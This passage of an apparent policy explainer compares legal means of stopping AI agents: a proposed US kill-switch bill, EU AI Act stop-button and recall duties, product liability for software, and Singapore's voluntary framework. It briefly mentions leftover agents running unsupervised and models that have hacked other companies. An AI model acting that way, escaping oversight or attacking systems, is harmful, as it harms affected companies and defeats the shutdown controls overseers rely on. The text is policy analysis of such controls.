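Other bills deal with reporting and audits. Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have barred states from placing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. According to a summary Trahan published in November, the bill would keep state laws that offer more protection. Even the original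 version might have allowed a state law requiring deployers to remove leftover agents, since such a law falls outside those three subjects.

### Stop buttons and recalls in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, places duties on both providers and deployers of AI systems. Most of the duties relevant here concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider of an agent may be a different company from the developer of the model inside it. An employer that builds a high-risk agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

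Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure and bring it to a safe halt. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system on the market breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system stops further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider that hosts an agent can recall it by refusing access, but if customers have installed the agent on their own machines, the provider will probably need their help.

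Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

If the manager who oversees a large employer's agent for ranking job applications leaves and the employer appoints nobody else, the employer is probably breaking the oversight rule, even if the agent works perfectly. This rule is closer to a ban on leftover agents than anything in the American bill. But the provider would have no duty to recall the agent, because an agent without a supervisor can still meet every design rule. The Act does not expressly require the employer to remove the agent's passwords, scheduled emails or sub-agents after suspending its use. Data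 protection law may separately require the employer to delete the applicants' records.

National authorities can order a provider or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and can set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authorities can ban or restrict the system themselves. Fines for breaking the provider or deployer duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

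These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Even then, the rules will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, so an agent that nobody has touched for years is among the least likely to be covered. Existing systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

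The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that most agents use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Like the American bill, the Act excludes research and testing before a model's release, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether those include cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the agents operated in the real world by accident.

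The invoice agent would escape almost all of this, since copying amounts into an accounting system is not a high-risk use.

### Liability for software after its sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays for harm caused by defective products. It expressly includes software, so a company that sells a defective AI agent can be liable even if the victim can't show that the company was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985, which were written with physical goods in mind.

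A manufacturer could usually defend itself by showing that a defect did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through another company.

Suppose a family buys an agent to organise its files and later forgets about it. Two years later, an update introduces a fault, and the agent deletes the family's photographs. The company is likely to be liable because it controlled the update. It could also be liable if it knew of a dangerous flaw and never sent a fix, but it would have a good defence if it had sent one and the family had not installed it. If the company had sold an agent that could not be updated, the family would have to rely on a defect that existed at the time of sale.

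The definition of control concerns updates and modifications, so a remote kill switch alone might not meet it, but a company that can switch off an agent can usually update it too. Liability for later defects gives companies a reason to maintain the agents they still control, but it may also tempt them to give up control. A developer that sells downloadable weights is less exposed to liability for defects that appear later, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

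The directive would not cover most cleanup costs. Only individuals can claim, for injury and for damage to property or data. They cannot claim for property used only for professional purposes or for data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its machines. Leaving an agent running does not by itself make a deployer liable as a manufacturer, although the deployer might be liable under national negligence law.

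If the company that sold the agent no longer exists, a victim may be able to claim against an importer or, in some cases, a distributor. If nobody is left to pay, the directive lets governments compensate victims through a new or existing scheme but does not require them to. Most claims also expire ten years after the product went on sale, when a leftover agent could still be running.

### Singapore's guidance for deployers

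Singapore addresses deployers most directly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) advises organisations that build their own agents or buy them to limit what each agent can reach, tie its identity to an accountable person or department, decide which actions need human approval, and plan how to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

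This advice would have helped the company with the invoice agent, because someone in accounts would have been responsible for it after its creator left. The advice also has no revenue threshold or list of high-risk uses. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that keeps no list of its agents is not very likely to follow it.

| Law or framework | Who has to act | When | What they must do | Status in December 2026 |
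|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest companies that offer AI to others | At all times; after a covered incident | Keep a kill switch; report the incident and obey orders | In a House committee |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The provider | When a system breaks the rules | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The deployer | During use | Oversee the system, and suspend use if it seems dangerous | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
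| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer or distributor | After a defect harms an individual | Pay compensation | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | The deployer | Before and during use | Limit the agent, name someone accountable and plan how to stop it | Voluntary |

### Arguments over mandated kill switches

Critics of the American bill fear that a government could use a shutdown order as a political weapon. The Next Web notes that the power would go to an administration already in a dispute with Anthropic. The government barred the company from federal work after it refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and Anthropic is suing. Foreign governments have similar worries about depending on American models. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters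 reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told US diplomats to play down fears of an American "kill switch".

In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) replies that the government has already shut down models without such a law. In June it used an export rule against Anthropic's two most powerful models. Lieu argues that this was a blunt trade measure with no defined thresholds or intermediate steps, whereas the bill would restrict a system first and shut it down only as a last resort.

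The bill would add a new power without limiting the old one, and its safeguards are weak, although Lieu is right that rejecting it would not remove the danger of misuse. The Secretary has to consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and the company's first appeal goes back to the Secretary. The Secretary must consider the graduated steps when writing the rules, and an order must be proportionate, but the text does not expressly make shutdown a last resort. Requiring a judge to confirm any order within a few days would address much of the objection and still allow a fast response.

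Attackers could also exploit a kill switch. If they took control of it or forged a convincing government order, they could cut off every business that relied on the model. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Lieu's article addresses this risk, and the bill does not specifically require companies to protect the switch. The objection is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can already turn them off and attackers could already target that ability. The bill would mainly add a channel for federal orders, so CISA's rules should specify how a company verifies that an order is genuine.

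A shutdown can also harm people who rely on the system. The bill would require CISA, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but CISA would not have to make companies act on either.

Downloaded weights are the hardest problem for the sponsors. Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can change a model however they like once they have downloaded it. This is slightly too broad, since a company that earned $500 million from hosting an expensive open-weight model could meet the bill's definition. But the bill would not cover someone running the same model privately. Lieu argues that Congress should start with closed models because they are the ones already hacking other companies. That fairly described the summer's incidents, but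 the argument will be less persuasive as open-weight models catch up.

The law might push customers towards models that nobody can switch off. A foreign hospital that lost access to Anthropic's models in June has good reason to prefer a model whose weights it can keep on its own computers. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects the opposite. He thinks developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. Both could be true of different customers. A bank that fears an agent it can't control may want a way to shut it down, but will probably want to control the shutdown mechanism itself.

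The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. Support for that requirement does not settle whether the government should be able to order a shutdown.

Lieu compares the AI Kill Switch Act to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. When an American carmaker recalls a car for a safety defect, it must write to the registered owners and generally must fix the fault for free, though many owners never bring the car in. The bill, by contrast, has no register of deployers and no duty to repair what an agent has damaged, so an AI company could obey every order it received and leave its customers and their victims to handle whatever the orders didn't cover.
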